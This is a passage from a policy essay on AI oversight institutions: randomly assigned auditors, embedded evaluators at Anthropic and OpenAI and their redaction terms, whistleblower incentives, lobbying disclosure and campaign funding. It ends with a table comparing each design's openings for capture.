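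The government can judge regulators by outcomes for car crashes but not for catastrophes, because even a lax regulator would probably go years without one. It would instead have to judge the quality of each regulator's methods, which requires the technical knowledge it wanted the regulators to supply. That knowledge barely exists for AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to check.

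An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a better safeguard is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Factories there had hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some of 473 plants, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Random assignment would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on for new ideas, but it would prevent clients from dropping auditors for honest reports.

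### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies began a voluntary version of outside auditing in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. It can still require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what information belongs in those categories.

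OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms shown for METR are from its first published assessment at Anthropic, which it began in August.

| Assessor | Staff and time | What the company can keep out of the report | What the assessor can still disclose |
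|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

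The staffing figures for METR come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which adds that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's and that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September.

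METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first substantial result. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

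An earlier METR review had formally weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. They had worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, and a company has more reason to remove material when an assessor has seen more.

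Access still revealed something outsiders could not have learned. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, but it called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low. But it said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which we would not expect from a fully captured assessor.

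Members of the British Parliament then tried to see the evidence. In a letter of December 4, White refused on Anthropic's behalf to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason to withhold the material from publication but not from Parliament (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

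No law obliged Anthropic to agree. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the company had already declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify it.

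Anthropic has compared its assessors to the examiners that governments station inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority, but even they can become too friendly with the banks. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision for its president and found that staff deferred too much to the banks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedding "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access, resources or influence over a company's decisions. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support assessors' funding, access and independence. A government could fund assessors through a levy on developers and assign them to companies itself, as the Gujarat regulator did.

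### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a danger before any assessor does, but speaking up can cost them money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it and risked losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists reported it.

Rewards appear to encourage employees to expose fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where those who report fraud against the government can keep part of the money it recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health-care fraud may be easier for staff to spot, but the gap is large. Most of the employees who gave their names lost their jobs or had their duties changed.

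If whistleblowers are rewarded with a share of the fine, they get nothing for reporting a dangerous experiment that breaks no law. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting AI employees who report a substantial catastrophic danger even if the company has not broken the law, but it doesn't offer them a reward. Paying for warnings would attract more of them, including exaggerated ones, so someone competent would have to check each report before acting on it.

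### Disclosure of lobbying

Disclosure rules have helped researchers, who needed them to match lenders' lobbying to their mortgages. The evidence that disclosure changes policy is much weaker, and making a conflict of interest public does not remove it. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter sent in September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked why Matt Clifford could take a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. His appointment at Anthropic was public knowledge, and he had intended to keep both jobs.

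Disclosure can even backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough. A minister who learns that an expert works for a reactor company may also discount the expert's advice too little, so disclosure works better when the minister can also consult an independent expert.

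### Campaign limits and public funding

The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* prevents Congress from limiting independent political spending by companies, and lower courts soon extended the principle to donations to super PACs. A cap on AI super PACs would therefore need a new ruling or a constitutional amendment. The decision also struck down bans on such company spending in about half the states. The economists Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared those states with the rest and found that the decision raised Republicans' chances of winning state house seats by about four percentage points. Outside money can thus affect who wins, even though the AI industry's spending did poorly in 2026. The study does not show what happened to safety laws.

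Public funding avoids the constitutional problem because candidates choose whether to take it. Seattle gives each resident four $25 vouchers to donate to local candidates. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen estimated that the programme raised the number of donors by about 350% and the number of candidates by 86%. But public money can favour people with strong views. Mitchell Kilborn and Arjun Vishwanath found that publicly funded state legislators represented their districts less well than those who raised private money.

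Neither reform would stop a company from influencing how officials estimate a risk.

### Paying someone to speak for the public

A rich donor can solve Olson's problem without any change in the law. In the earlier example of ten firms, a $50 million campaign could spare the public an expected loss of $10 billion. A donor willing to give one cent to spare strangers a dollar of harm would value the campaign at $100 million, so she would pay the full $50 million herself.

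Many public-interest groups start this way. In the political scientist Jack Walker's 1980 survey of American interest groups, nearly nine in ten citizens' groups had needed outside money to get started. Such groups can be effective, as the Union of Concerned Scientists was in the hearing on emergency cooling.

The donor also decides which dangers a group works on, and the donor's interests may not match the public's. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest funders of AI safety work, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. They may well have hoped to make AI safer, but a group that depends on their money has a reason to go easy on Anthropic. Groups funded by membership fees answer to more people, though they raise more money when members are frightened. Donors and members can therefore pay for groups that speak for the public without making those groups representative. Several groups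 with different funders would be safer than one, because each could expose the others' exaggerations.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Failure it addresses | New opening for capture |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with near-miss damages | Companies ignore harm to others | Hired experts dispute the odds, and companies hide small accidents |
| Compulsory insurance or a pool | Companies cannot pay for large losses | The industry lobbies for a low cap |
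| Licensed private regulators | Government lacks technical knowledge | Companies choose the most lenient regulator |
| Voluntary certification | Legislation is slow | Developers gain legal protection for little effort |
| Embedded assessors | Outsiders cannot see the evidence | The company controls access and redactions |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees fear retaliation | Rivals or reward-seekers exaggerate dangers |
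| Lobbying disclosure | Influence is secret | Officials trust advisers who have admitted a conflict |
| Public campaign funding | Candidates depend on donors | Small groups with strong views direct public money |
| Donor and membership groups | The public is unorganised | Funders choose which dangers matter |

Some of these proposals offset each other's weaknesses. Protected whistleblowers make it harder to hide near misses, and an insurer with its own money at risk has more reason to hire a strict auditor than the insured company does. The weakest combination would be Ball's legal protection with a certifier that the developer chose and paid, because neither the courts nor the certifier could then do much to constrain the company.

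Most of the designs also need a law, and the companies they would restrain can lobby over its details. A legislature that couldn't pass a strict safety rule may pass a liability law with a cap that favors the companies. Assigning auditors at random would be comparatively easy where a law such as Illinois's already requires audits, because companies would still pay for an audit and would lose only the power to choose the auditor.
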